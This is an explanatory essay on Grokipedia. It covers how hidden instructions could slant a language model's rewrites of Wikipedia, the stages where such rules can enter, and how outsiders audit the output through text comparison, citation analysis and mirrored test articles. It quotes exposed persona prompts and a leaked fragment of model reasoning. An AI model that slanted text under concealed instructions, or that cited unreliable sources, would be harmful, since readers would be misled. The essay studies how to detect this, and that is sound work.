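# Ideological rewriting of encyclopedias by language models, and whether outsiders can detect the instructions behind it

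## How a language model is set to rewrite an encyclopedia, and what outsiders can see

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia whose articles come from Grok, a large language model (a program trained on an enormous body of text to produce more text). Grok's developer, xAI, which Elon Musk founded, opened the site on 27 October 2025. The landing page showed 885,279 articles the next day, while the English Wikipedia had more than seven million, according to Michigan Public's *What Wikipedia and Grokipedia are saying about each other*. Musk presented the site as an alternative to the volunteer-written Wikipedia, which he had taken to calling "Wokepedia".

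Much of Grokipedia was copied or adapted from Wikipedia, whose licence allows this with attribution. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a comparison of the two sites, found that 56% of the Grokipedia articles it covered carried that licence, and that these were on average 90% similar to their Wikipedia counterparts. *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025), a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, gives the example of the "Monday" entry, which was a 96% match but left out the 22 references. Grok had heavily reworked other articles or written them from scratch. Journalists who spot-checked the site soon reported that it leaned toward Musk's political opinions.

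A company that uses a model to write an encyclopedia can instruct it to lean politically and keep the instruction private. The full instructions behind Grokipedia do not appear to be public. A reader who suspects a political instruction therefore has to find out three things from the outside: whether the text leans, whether an instruction made it lean, and what the instruction was. These are easy to conflate. 404 Media's *Grokipedia Is the Antithesis of Everything That Makes Wikipedia Good, Useful, and Human* moves within one sentence from how the site reads to the claim that Musk essentially told a model to make an anti-woke encyclopedia. He may have, but the way the articles read can't establish that.

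### What Musk has said about the task

In September 2025, before the site existed, Musk described the process at a conference run by the technology podcast All-In. He said that Grok reads a page and identifies "what is true, partially true or false, or missing" (Fortune, 2025). It then writes a new version that removes the false statements, corrects the half-truths and adds the missing context. Telecom Live's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* places the remark in a plan to clean up the text on which Grok trains, so an encyclopedia was not the original purpose. Musk also meant the plan to cover books, PDFs and websites.

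All-In's *Elon Musk*, a podcast episode from four days after the launch, has a fuller account. xAI had first trained a version of Grok for what Musk called "cogent analysis", which meant breaking an argument into its axioms and checking that they are probably true, that they don't contradict one another, and that the conclusion follows. Staff then told this version to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify, and delete". It was to research each article on the public internet, fix mistakes and add a lot more context.

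These are an owner's paraphrases, not prompts. Taken at face value, they aren't political, since every encyclopedia wants fewer falsehoods. Any politics would be in whatever determines what counts as a half-truth and which context is missing. Musk hinted at this on the podcast when he told the hosts that propaganda sometimes consists of facts that are "technically true" but give a wrong picture of a person or an event. An instruction based on that idea would have the model change sentences that contain no error. Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out* quotes his reason for launching late, which was "to do more work to purge out the propaganda." Presumably somebody at xAI looked at an early version, disliked how it leaned and changed something. The change could have been a new prompt, more training or a list of barred websites.

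### From many editors to one model

Political encyclopedias are much older than language models. Prospect cites the Great Soviet Encyclopedia of 1926, whose makers wanted to show that socialist culture was superior. Conservapedia has offered American conservatives an alternative to Wikipedia since 2006. Two projects from 2023 are closer to Grokipedia in method because they start from Wikipedia's text. Ruwiki adapts the Russian Wikipedia to Russian government policy, and researchers have since compared the two. Qiuwen Baike adapts the Chinese Wikipedia to Chinese government policy.

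An operator can give a language model an editorial rule once, in a few lines of text, and the model can then apply it to hundreds of thousands of articles without anyone else hearing of it. With human editors, the rule has to reach every one of them, and any of them can misread it, argue with it or give it to a journalist. In *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, McGrady (2025) describes Grokipedia less as a successor to Wikipedia than as a return to an older, top-down control of knowledge. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) argues that an AI system now mediates the editorial decisions that an open community used to make. Outsiders can follow Wikipedia's disputes through public edits, reversions and talk-page arguments, but they can see only as much of a model's working as its operator chooses to show.

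However, a model that applies the same rule 885,000 times should leave a more regular pattern than volunteers, who apply rules inconsistently. Statistical comparison is good at finding regular patterns.

### Where an instruction can enter

An editorial rule is an instruction about what to add, remove, reword or cite when the model rewrites an article. The rule is hidden if outsiders cannot read it. xAI has published little about its system, but any system that does what Musk described must go through roughly these steps, and an editorial rule can be introduced at each one.

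1. *A program picks the source article.* Somebody has to settle which Wikipedia pages to copy, which to rewrite and which to leave out. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), a study of pages on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, found that Grokipedia's selection favours controversial pages with a lot of editing activity. That could reflect a taste for controversy. It could also follow from Musk's stated criterion, since popular pages tend to attract editors.

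2. *The model receives its system prompt.* This is the standing text that an operator gives a model before any request, and it is the commonest place for an editorial rule. An invented example would be "Do not call a politician far-right unless the politician accepts the label." A few lines can do a great deal. 404 Media found Grok's website exposing the prompts for its chat characters, one of which begins by telling the model that it has an "ELEVATED and WILD voice" and is "a crazy conspiracist". The same underlying model also plays a doctor and a therapist.

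3. *The model retrieves other sources.* It searches the web and reads what comes back. A rule here can bar some websites or rank others higher, and it need never mention politics. Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger, in *Grokipedia*, traced several inaccuracies in his own entry to bad sources, so what the search returns plainly matters. But an odd mix of sources is weak evidence of a rule. The blog post *Grokipedia mockery, pt. 2* passes on a count in which Reuters, CNN, *The Guardian* and *The New York Times* turn up much more rarely among Grokipedia's citations than among Wikipedia's, and the public broadcaster NPR slightly more often. A blacklist of liberal media would be a strange one if it spared NPR. Paywalls and blocks on automated readers could produce some of the same gaps.

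4. *The model writes a draft.* Here it chooses words, order and length. The operator can add a checking pass with a prompt of its own, or have the model write several drafts and keep whichever scores best on some scale. Many Grokipedia articles carry the label "Fact-checked by Grok", which suggests a pass of this kind without revealing the standard it applies.

5. *The model edits the article later.* Readers send in suggestions and Grok accepts or refuses them. Grok also makes suggestions to itself: by early 2026 these were more than three-quarters of the total, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), which draws on data from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. A rule about what to accept can tilt an article that began as neutral, one small addition at a time.

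A model can also be biased without a written instruction. It picks up habits of wording from its training text, and developers then train it further by rewarding some answers over others. Musk has said that xAI trained Grok in critical thinking before setting it to work on Wikipedia, and somebody had to decide which arguments counted as cogent. Under the September plan, an instruction from 2025 could keep shaping articles long after xAI deleted it, if the company trained later versions of Grok on pages that an earlier version had rewritten. An inspector who read the current system prompt would not find that instruction.

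### What a slant consists of

A slant is a systematic tilt of text toward one political side, through wording, emphasis, omission or choice of sources. Here is a neutral sentence about an invented city:

> In 2019 the city council raised the minimum wage to $15 an hour. Over the next year, restaurant pay rose by 6% and restaurant employment fell by 1%, according to the state labour office.

And here are four rewrites, each of which makes the council look worse.

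| Change | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|
| Loaded wording | In 2019 the city council forced a $15 minimum wage on employers; over the next year restaurant pay crept up by 6% and restaurant employment slumped by 1%, according to the state labour office. |
| Omission | In 2019 the city council raised the minimum wage to $15 an hour; over the next year restaurant employment fell by 1%, according to the state labour office. |
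| Changed emphasis | Restaurant employment fell by 1% in the year after the city council's 2019 decision to raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour, according to the state labour office, which also recorded a 6% rise in restaurant pay. |
| Changed source | In 2019 the city council raised the minimum wage to $15 an hour; over the next year restaurant pay rose by 2% and restaurant employment fell by 5%, according to a survey by the restaurant owners' association. |

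Suppose that the owners' association really did publish those figures, having surveyed only its own members. Then a fact-checker who looked for false numbers would pass all four versions. (The same techniques work just as well in the council's favour: the council "won" workers a $15 wage, the job losses vanish, a trade union supplies the statistics.)

*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* examined the real site and found that the network of who does what to whom was largely the same in both encyclopedias. The main difference was in evaluative language, which was more moralized and more concerned with conflict in Grokipedia. This difference falls mostly under loaded wording in the table, and a comparison of facts alone would miss it.

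Grokipedia also makes plain errors. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, reports that it merged him, a journalism professor, with a dead baseball coach of the same name. Tuquero found that it had added a line about the death of the singer Feist's father and cited a ranking of Canadian rock songs as the source. Neither mistake favours a political side, but such errors add noise that an auditor has to separate from political slant.

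The definition requires a slant to be systematic, so a single example cannot establish one; many articles have to move in the same direction. Measuring that movement requires a baseline, which is the text or behaviour that the auditor treats as the starting point. For Grokipedia the obvious baseline is the Wikipedia article on the same subject, and the two articles form a matched pair. Comparing them shows which way the rewrite moved and how far, but not where neutral lies. If Wikipedia's article already leaned left, a move to the right might have ended in the middle.

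### Four levels of access

What an auditor can learn depends on what the operator lets the auditor touch.

At Level 1, an auditor sees only the published text, and can collect matched pairs and measure the differences between them. Grokipedia offered about this much at launch. 404 Media found no version history, and two weeks later Tuquero found no feature for viewing past edits, although Michigan Public reported in the same week as 404 Media that users could see an article's edit history.

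Level 2 adds the edit queue, Grokipedia's public list of suggested changes with the model's decision on each. According to *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, a December 2025 report in The Verge, a reader suggests a change by highlighting a passage, clicking a button and filling in a form that summarises the change, with room for new text and supporting sources. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* that the suggestion is marked "in review", then "approved" or "rejected", and, if approved, finally "implemented". Every article has a public log of these outcomes, and they call the logs "the only substantial public window" into how the system governs its own content.

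Grokipedia has offered level 2 since late 2025, with interruptions. A site-wide live feed of edits stopped working early in 2026, and editing stopped from April until September. Version 0.3 arrived around 1 October with a redesigned page for live edits, and is covered in a Chinese technology report, IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026). Adair writes that, as of November 2026, the site shows readers' requests and whether Grok approved them, which is much less than Wikipedia, which records every change and who made it.

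At level 3, the auditor can submit test articles, which are texts written or altered to see how the model rewrites them. The most informative are mirrored test articles, two texts that are identical except for the political side of their subject, such as a senator's biography with only the party changed. The auditor needs to submit each pair many times, because a model can respond differently to the same request and a single pair of rewrites might differ by chance. Grokipedia has never offered this. Its suggestion form accepts outside text, but it returns only a decision about one passage in a live article, and the auditor can't rerun it under the same conditions. Anyone can ask the Grok chatbot to rewrite an article, but the auditor's own request would then take the place of Grokipedia's editorial rules.

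Work at any of these levels is a black-box audit, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs, without the instructions, the internal logs or the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). At level 4, the auditor reads the prompts and the logs of what the model received and produced at each step. xAI has not given outsiders this access for Grokipedia, and CJR notes that many of Grok's processes remain largely invisible despite Musk's claims that they should be open-source.

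The closest outsiders have come to seeing Grok's instructions is a phrase 404 Media noticed in Grokipedia's article on the Spanish Wikipedia: "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki". It was apparently part of the model's working, left in the finished text by accident. 404 Media took it as a sign that xAI had programmed Grok not to link to Wikipedia, which seems likely. The article still listed Wikimedia pages among its sources, but without hyperlinks, so if the rule exists, Grok followed it only in part. The rule would also concern only citations, so the phrase doesn't show what Grok's instructions contain on politics.

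## The case that the rewriting corrects a bias already there

Musk was still praising Wikipedia in January 2021, but from 2022 on he complained to its co-founder Jimmy Wales that the site was "losing its objectivity", was "overly controlled by mainstream media" and had "a non-trivial left-wing bias", as Molly White recounts in the newsletter Citation Needed. In a September 2025 post, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called Wikipedia "hopelessly biased" and said left-wing activists maintain the biographies and fight reasonable corrections (reproduced in White 2025). He argued that the harm spreads because Google often ranks Wikipedia first and AI companies train on it.

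Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to represent, in proportion, the significant views that reliable sources have published, so an editor who follows it perfectly will reproduce whatever lean those sources have. Johnson, Liou and colleagues, most of whom work for the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, accept this in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025). They write that the policy is about impartial summaries and not impartial content. Grok made a hostile version of the same point in Grokipedia's article on Wikipedia. Michigan Public quotes the article as alleging that reliance on such sources can reinforce "institutional biases in academia and media."

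If the press and the universities lean left, and Wikipedia's editors lean left when they choose among them, then the Wikipedia article starts out left of centre and any honest correction has to move it right. The corrected article will also cite different sources, and the changes will be larger in articles about politicians than in articles about beetles. An auditor would therefore find all of these changes even if the rewriting had only corrected the existing bias.

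A little algebra makes the difficulty plain. Let W and G be the positions of a Wikipedia article and its Grokipedia counterpart on some left–right scale, and let N be the neutral point. Then

G − W = (N − W) + (G − N)

where N − W is the correction that Wikipedia needed and G − N is Grokipedia's own slant. Comparing the two articles gives only the sum. If W is −2 and G is +1, the article has moved three points to the right. With neutral at 0, two of those points are correction and one is slant. With neutral at +1, Grokipedia got it exactly right.

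The critics' favourite evidence for a lean in the sources comes from AllSides, a company that rates the politics of news outlets. It looked up 29 right-leaning outlets and found that Wikipedia's editors had classed 22 as generally unreliable or worse and had reached no consensus on another five. The editors had classed 84% of the left-leaning outlets as generally reliable. These ratings are very lopsided, but AllSides rates outlets for lean, not accuracy, so the count would look the same if the right-leaning outlets simply got more things wrong. The ratings also affect only part of Wikipedia, since Johnson and colleagues cite a finding that only 23% of English articles use any source on the editors' list.

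### What researchers have measured

Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared Wikipedia with the expert-written Encyclopædia Britannica. They matched 3,918 pairs of articles on US politics from the two sites as they stood on 8 June 2012. They scored each article's slant by counting its uses of 1,000 phrases that one party's members of Congress use more than the other's ("death tax" for Republicans, "estate tax" for Democrats). A negative slant means the article's vocabulary is more Democratic. They defined bias as the slant's distance from zero in either direction.

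Wikipedia's average slant was −0.06 and Britannica's was −0.02, on a scale from about −0.6 to 0.6. Wikipedia's average bias was 0.14, twice Britannica's. But Wikipedia's articles were more than twice as long, and longer articles have more room for partisan phrases. When Greenstein and Zhu controlled for length, the gap in slant shrank from 0.036 to 0.013. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly closer to neutral than Britannica.

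The lean also varied by topic. Wikipedia's articles on government, corporations and civil rights were more Democratic than Britannica's, while its articles on immigration were more Republican. The 438 biographies of American politicians, the sort of article Sacks complained about, had the same average slant in both encyclopedias.

Greenstein and Zhu also found that articles with more revisions were less biased. The effect is small. Doubling the number of revisions is associated with a fall in bias of about 0.01, and the average article was still biased after 1,924 revisions. Among the most heavily revised articles, though, the difference from Britannica was negligible. This evidence suggests that the popular, much-edited pages Musk's project favours are the ones that least need correcting, which weakens the case for the project.

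Critics of Wikipedia now cite Rozado (2024), *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, more than any other study. It is a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Rozado took 1,628 politically charged terms, mostly names of public figures, from existing lists, and collected paragraphs that mention them from a 2022 copy of the English Wikipedia. An OpenAI model then labelled the sentiment toward each term as positive, neutral or negative. The labels were more negative for right-leaning figures than for left-leaning ones among US presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and among Western prime ministers. Rozado calls the tendency mild to moderate, and did not find it for British members of parliament or American think tanks. Bayer (2024), reviewing the report for the Signpost, the newspaper of Wikipedia's own community, granted that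 it contained "ample quantitative evidence".

Wikipedia can use a person's name with negative sentiment without being biased. To check the method, Rozado confirmed that Wikipedia uses Joseph Goebbels's name with mostly negative sentiment. That is a fair check on a measure of sentiment, but nobody would call the result a bias. Sentiment analysis usually can't separate a hostile sentence from a neutral sentence about something bad, which is why Johnson and colleagues advise against using it without tight controls. Rozado foresaw one form of the objection, that right-wing figures might make angrier statements which Wikipedia merely reports, and so told the model to label how the text used the name. That doesn't solve the problem for events, because even the most neutral account of a governor going to prison will still score as negative.

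A newer study, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), placed 1,394 government members from around the world on nine scales, using political scientists' codings of their parties' positions. Four language models then rated each article from "strongly biased against" its subject to "strongly biased in favor". The models rated Wikipedia's articles as slightly more favorable to politicians whose parties support LGBT equality or immigration. An increase of one standard deviation on the LGBT scale corresponded to a rating 0.077 points higher, on a range of four points. A party's position on the economic left-right scale made no significant difference. Most language models lean left, so these four might have missed some of Wikipedia's bias.

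Wikipedia probably leans mildly left on some subjects and by some measures, which is far from "hopelessly biased". Johnson and colleagues point to research that traces the lean in US politics largely to which articles exist, and much less to what those articles contain. Rewriting a million existing articles would leave that kind of bias mostly unchanged.

### What Grokipedia's critics concede

Eleven days before Grokipedia's launch, Taha Yasseri, a professor of technology and society at Trinity College Dublin, wrote that Musk was right that Wikipedia is biased. In *Grokipedia* (Yasseri, 2025), he gives two causes. Wikipedia inherits the biases of the media and academia it draws on, and people who volunteer for such a project tend to share values and often politics. But Yasseri expected a model trained on the same material to reproduce the same biases and hide them under smooth prose, whereas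 Wikipedia shows disagreements in its talk pages and edit histories. Later comparisons have mostly placed Grokipedia to the right of Wikipedia, which counts against his forecast of inherited bias, but the loss of visible disagreement he expected did occur.

Adair, who founded PolitiFact, would give Grok's prose a D, but he thinks Grokipedia adds content and context that Wikipedia often lacks and can bring balance to articles that need it. The two sites' biographies of him are a useful comparison because he knows the facts. Wikipedia's has 700 words and no errors, but it dwells on trivial events, underplays larger ones and contains no criticism of his work. Grokipedia's has 5,600 words and 32 errors, about one every 175 words, and explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. An accurate article can evidently be unbalanced, and correcting the balance doesn't make an article more accurate.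 Renée DiResta, a researcher and one of Grokipedia's sharper critics, said on a Lawfare podcast that her own entry was "two-thirds fantastic and one-third insane".

Although Sanger has attacked Wikipedia's neutrality for years, he gave his Grokipedia entry only a C. It contained an invented claim that his family was only nominally religious, and it implied that he had opposed open editing, even though he brought that model to Wikipedia. He liked the wider range of sources, which he thought made for richer detail.

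Sanger also had ChatGPT 4o rate the neutrality of the introductions to both encyclopedias' articles on eleven controversial topics, from 1 (most neutral) to 5 (most biased). Wikipedia averaged 3.5 and Grokipedia 2.1. Sanger acknowledges that the sample is too small and that he had originally picked the topics to illustrate Wikipedia's bias. Almost any rival would compare well with Wikipedia on topics chosen that way.

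The instructions he gave ChatGPT matter at least as much. He told it to count an article as biased if it implied that one side of a widely debated question was correct, and a debate among the affected public was enough to qualify. Wikipedia's introduction on alternative medicine got a 5, partly for the word "pseudoscience". Under that definition, an encyclopedia loses marks for stating a scientific finding that many people reject. Vlahos and colleagues used a definition modelled on Wikipedia's policy, which asks for views in proportion and warns against exaggerating fringe ones. All four of their models, including Grok, rated Wikipedia as more neutral. The articles also differed, so the definition can't fully explain the opposite result, and 86% of the ratings stayed the same when Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and reran 100 pairs. Still, anyone who asks a model whether a text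 is neutral has to decide first what neutral means, which is most of what Musk and Wikipedia's editors disagree about.

### How far the argument goes

Musk and Sacks are right that Wikipedia can't serve as a neutral baseline. Johnson and colleagues write that no neutral body of knowledge exists to compare it with. They add that when a rival encyclopedia has deliberately adopted different policies, finding that its content differs may be trivial. A finding that Grokipedia is to the right of Wikipedia confirms only that xAI did roughly what Musk announced.

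Bias in the original article doesn't show that the rewrite is any good. The rewrite might overcorrect, or replace a true but slanted statement with a false one. The editorial rule could also be one-sided even if every change it produced were an improvement. A model told to remove only left-wing framing would fix half of the problem and leave the encyclopedia leaning right.

If the rewriting is an even-handed correction, it should move some articles left and others right. If Wikipedia's immigration articles still lean Republican relative to Britannica's, as they did in 2012, some of them should move left. Articles about British members of parliament should hardly move. Above all, a politician's ideology should have less to do with how kindly the article treats them after the rewrite than before. Vlahos and colleagues found that ideology accounted for about 6% of the variation in their ratings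 of Wikipedia and 22% for Grokipedia. The ratings came from models, not people, but it is hard to see how removing a political bias would produce that pattern.

### Three baselines

The right baseline for an audit depends on the claim being tested. Wikipedia is the easiest to use, and it is enough to prove that the rewriting moved articles systematically in one direction. The auditor needs the version of each page that Grok read, since Wikipedia's editors keep changing the pages. But comparing the two versions, for any number of articles, can't show how much of the shift was justified.

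Of the three baselines, only a judgment of the content can prove a rewrite more or less accurate than the original. Specialists could read both versions of an article without knowing which is which, check the claims against the evidence, and decide whether the added context belongs there. This is slow, and critics who believe that academia leans left won't accept a panel of academics as neutral. Checkable errors, such as Adair's 32, are harder to dismiss than judgments about emphasis. Using Britannica as the baseline would take less work than convening a panel, but by Greenstein and Zhu's measure it leans slightly Democratic too, and the zero on their scale is only a midpoint between two American parties.

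An auditor can test whether an encyclopedia treats Republicans and Democrats alike without having a neutral text to compare it with. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) applies this test, and also places politicians by their votes in Congress, a measure independent of both encyclopedias. The test should be applied to the finished articles rather than to the changes Grok made. If Wikipedia is harsher on Republicans, a fair correction will alter their biographies more than those of Democrats, so unequal changes are compatible with Musk's account. A difference between the finished articles doesn't prove bias either, because real politicians never match exactly. If one party's senators had committed more crimes, an accurate encyclopedia would be harder on that party.

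Mirrored test articles about two senators who differ only in party avoid both problems, because neither text has an older bias to correct and neither senator has behaved worse. If the two rewrites consistently differ, the system that produced them is treating the parties differently, and Wikipedia's faults can't explain it. Matching rewrites would prove much less, because a model that invented the same scandal for both senators would also pass the test.

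## The case that comparing published articles is enough

A company that keeps its instructions private still has to publish its encyclopedia. Anyone can download Grokipedia and Wikipedia, match the articles by title, and measure how far they differ and in which direction. Any slant in Grokipedia must be somewhere in those articles, so an auditor should be able to find it without xAI's help. *Epistemic Substitution* states more generally that outside audits can reveal systematic patterns in an algorithm's output even when outsiders can't inspect the algorithm.

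The method has already worked well once, on an encyclopedia that people altered by hand.

### Ruwiki, where the software kept a trail

Ruwiki, the adapted copy of the Russian Wikipedia, went online in June 2023. Its founder, Vladimir Medeyko, had directed Wikimedia Russia, an organisation that supports Wikipedia there. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compared the copy with the original across more than 1.9 million articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis cite that paper in *What did Elon change?*, their study of nearly all of Grokipedia, and thank Trokhymovych for suggestions.

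Both Russian sites run on MediaWiki, the free software behind Wikipedia. MediaWiki numbers every saved version of a page and records the number of the version it replaced. Trokhymovych and colleagues took the latest Ruwiki version of each page and looked for its pair of numbers in Wikipedia's history. If they found the pair, the page was an untouched copy. Otherwise, somebody at Ruwiki had edited it, and the researchers went back through the page's history to the last version that both sites shared. Ruwiki had made any changes between that version and the latest one. Wikipedia's later edits couldn't affect the comparison, because the baseline was the exact text that Ruwiki's editors had started from.

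Ruwiki's editors changed only 33,664 pages, or 1.75%, and in nearly half of those they altered only formatting, images, references and the like. But the changed pages account for about 14% of the Russian Wikipedia's page views. The editors changed 77.5% of the pages linked to both Russia and Ukraine.

Trokhymovych and colleagues had a language model summarise each change in at most 40 words, grouped the summaries by meaning, and then had the model reassign those that didn't fit their group. The largest group, about 24% of the edits, presented occupied Ukrainian territory as part of Russia, for instance by replacing "Donetsk Oblast" with "Donetsk People's Republic". Another 11% softened the language about the war, removing words such as "invasion", and 8% altered what articles said about sanctions. The editors often deleted references to Ukrainian government websites and added references to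 Russian ones. 53% of Ruwiki's edits were made during working hours on weekdays, compared with 40% of the Russian Wikipedia's, which might mean that Ruwiki pays its editors.

Someone unaware of Ruwiki's policy could reconstruct a good part of it from this list, though this wasn't necessary because Medeyko had already announced the aim of complying with Russian regulations. Comparing texts can therefore sometimes come quite close to identifying an editorial rule. It did here because the rule required particular words and the software let the researchers separate Ruwiki's edits from everyone else's.

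Grokipedia's articles don't carry version numbers that link them to Wikipedia, and the articles Grok wrote from scratch never shared a version with Wikipedia. Researchers have to match the articles by title and then estimate how much Grok changed.

### Finding the rewritten articles

The usual tool for this is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. A model trained for the purpose converts each passage into several hundred numbers or more, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists *a* and *b*, the standard measure of similarity is

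similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*. Real embeddings are too long to work through by hand, but the formula is the same for lists of two. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The lists (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Two identical passages score 1.

Triedman and Mantzarlis split 883,858 Grokipedia articles into chunks and compared the chunks in this way. The mean similarity to Wikipedia was 0.73 for the 2,056 articles on subjects that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, and 0.82 for the others. Of the controversial articles, 93% also lacked the licence that marks text adapted from Wikipedia, a far higher share than on the site as a whole. In a random sample of 30,000 articles, Grok had mostly rewritten those on politics, history, business, religion and people's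 lives, and had mostly adapted those on biology, computing and sport. Wikipedia's highest-quality articles were also much more likely than others to have been rewritten, which is easier to explain if the purpose was to change prominent articles than if it was to repair bad ones.

Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) looked at a smaller set in more detail in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*. They took the 20,000 most-edited English Wikipedia pages, found 17,790 of them on Grokipedia in November 2025, and scored each pair on eight measures of similarity. The averages in an earlier version of the study, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025), show why one measure isn't enough. Similarity of meaning averaged 0.86 and varied little from pair to pair, while the overlap in three-word sequences averaged only 0.37 and varied enormously. An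 article can evidently keep its subject and most of its meaning even when almost none of the original phrasing remains.

Mohammadi and Yasseri then combined the eight measures into a single score, weighted to capture as much of the variation as possible. The score captured 94% of it, and the article pairs fell into two groups. About 34% were highly similar and 66% had diverged. In the similar group, both encyclopedias' prose suited a reader in the tenth year of American schooling. In the divergent group, Wikipedia's prose suited a reader in the eleventh year and Grokipedia's a reader in the seventeenth, or about the end of a university degree. The most divergent subjects were geography, politics, history, business and religion.

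Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge that similarity scores can miss a single changed word, and that a single word can carry a slant. Suppose that an article has 40 chunks and that Grok copies 39 of them exactly. In the last chunk it changes "the council raised the minimum wage" to "the council forced a minimum wage on employers", and the similarity of that chunk falls to 0.8. The article's average is then 0.995, so nobody would examine it further. The opposite error is just as easy to make, because a low score can come from a change of format. Some Wikipedia articles consist largely of tables and lists where Grokipedia has paragraphs.

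I don't think single-word changes are a big obstacle to comparing articles that Grok mostly copied, because an ordinary file-comparison program will list every word that differs from the original.

 

The difficulty is greater for the two-thirds of articles that diverge, because such a program would flag nearly every sentence in them. An auditor can use similarity scores to identify those articles, but finding a slant also requires a measure of political leaning, which similarity scores don't provide.

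### What the articles cite

Citations are easier to measure than tone. Triedman and Mantzarlis checked the sources cited in Grokipedia and Wikipedia against Wikipedia editors' reliability ratings. Of Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics, 85.5% cited at least one source rated "generally unreliable", and 21.7% cited at least one that Wikipedia has blacklisted. Across Grokipedia, they found dozens of citations to sites like the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. Its article on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory about deaths among the Clintons' associates, cites Infowars twice with no warning about its reliability.

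Critics of Wikipedia dispute that list, and using it here is somewhat circular. Wikipedia's editors avoid sources because they are on the list, so any encyclopedia with a different policy would do worse. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore also used quality scores that outside scholars had compiled. By those scores, 1.9% of Wikipedia's controversial articles cited at least one source from the lowest category, compared with 6.4% of Grokipedia's.

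The number of citations probably doesn't explain the increase. Grokipedia had almost twice as many citations as Wikipedia overall, and a longer list of references has more chances to include a bad one, but doubling the references at Wikipedia's rate would raise the 1.9% only to about 3.8%. Controversial articles also tend to be heavily edited, and in heavily edited articles Grokipedia has fewer references than Wikipedia. However, most citations in both encyclopedias have no score, and a low-quality source isn't necessarily a right-wing one.

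Mohammadi and Yasseri measured each article's political lean by averaging existing ratings of the news outlets it cites. Researchers derive these ratings from the outlets' audiences on social media. They then subtracted Wikipedia's average from Grokipedia's to get the shift for each pair of articles. Near-copies hardly shifted, while the divergent articles shifted to the right on average, most strongly in religion, history, and literature and art. Politics was not among the subjects that shifted most, even though its articles were among the most heavily rewritten, so the amount Grok rewrote a subject evidently doesn't reliably predict how far its sources moved.

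Many of the divergent articles moved to the left, and the news outlets that Grokipedia cites most in them still lean mostly left. Trinity College Dublin's announcement of the research, *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), calls the shift in the sensitive subjects "consistent". That is true of the averages for those subjects, but readers could easily think that every article moved the same way.

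Ratings of outlets are crude in other ways too. A newspaper's news reports and editorials get the same score, and an article that cites a conservative magazine to refute it counts as having moved right. Using the same ratings for both encyclopedias helps, because an error that shifts every rating equally cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. An error in one outlet's rating still skews the comparison if Grokipedia cites that outlet far more often than Wikipedia does.

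The ratings also cover mainly news, which leaves out most of what Grokipedia cites. The October 2026 version of *Epistemic Substitution* sorted nearly 600,000 citations from 1,000 matched pairs into eight types of source. News made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. The share of academic sources was 2.7 times as high on Wikipedia. Grokipedia had 2.7 times Wikipedia's share of material from advocacy groups, charities and think tanks, and 4.9 times its share of user-generated content, such as posts and personal blogs. In articles on history and society, academic sources made up 36% of Wikipedia's citations and 14% of Grokipedia's.

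None of these types of source belongs to one political side, since think tanks and people on social media lean both ways. But a model that cites fewer historians and more advocacy groups can more easily choose a source that suits a conclusion, and rating only newspapers won't reveal this.

*Epistemic Substitution* used a language model to sort citations, and two people checked a sample. On 150 citations where a second model had agreed with the first, the two people agreed with each other 90% of the time, and the first model matched their shared answer in 134 of 135 cases. On 50 citations where the models had disagreed, the people agreed with each other only 30% of the time. Many of these harder cases fell on the border between news and opinion. Errors of this kind should not erase large differences, like the one in academic sources.

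Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links in Grokipedia to conversations that users of the social network X had held with the Grok chatbot and then shared. One sentence near the top of the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, relies on a conversation that began with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. An article can therefore turn against a politician because a stranger asked a hostile question and the search happened to return the answer, rather than because of an editorial rule. By September 2026 Grokipedia was also citing itself, 269 times across 29 of the 1,000 articles in *Epistemic Substitution*, including those on Iran and Israel.

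### Which way the wording leans

The obvious way to find the direction of a rewrite is to read the articles, as Triedman and Mantzarlis did with some of the least similar pairs. Wikipedia's article on media bias in the United States starts with the partisan newspapers of the eighteenth century, while Grokipedia's starts by defining the subject as an "empirically observed left-liberal slant" in major outlets. Grokipedia's articles on Keir Starmer, the British Labour politician, and Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat in Congress, give more prominence to controversies than Wikipedia's do. Triedman and Mantzarlis warn that these examples are far too few to generalise from, and a fair test would need to include Grokipedia's treatment of controversies involving conservatives.

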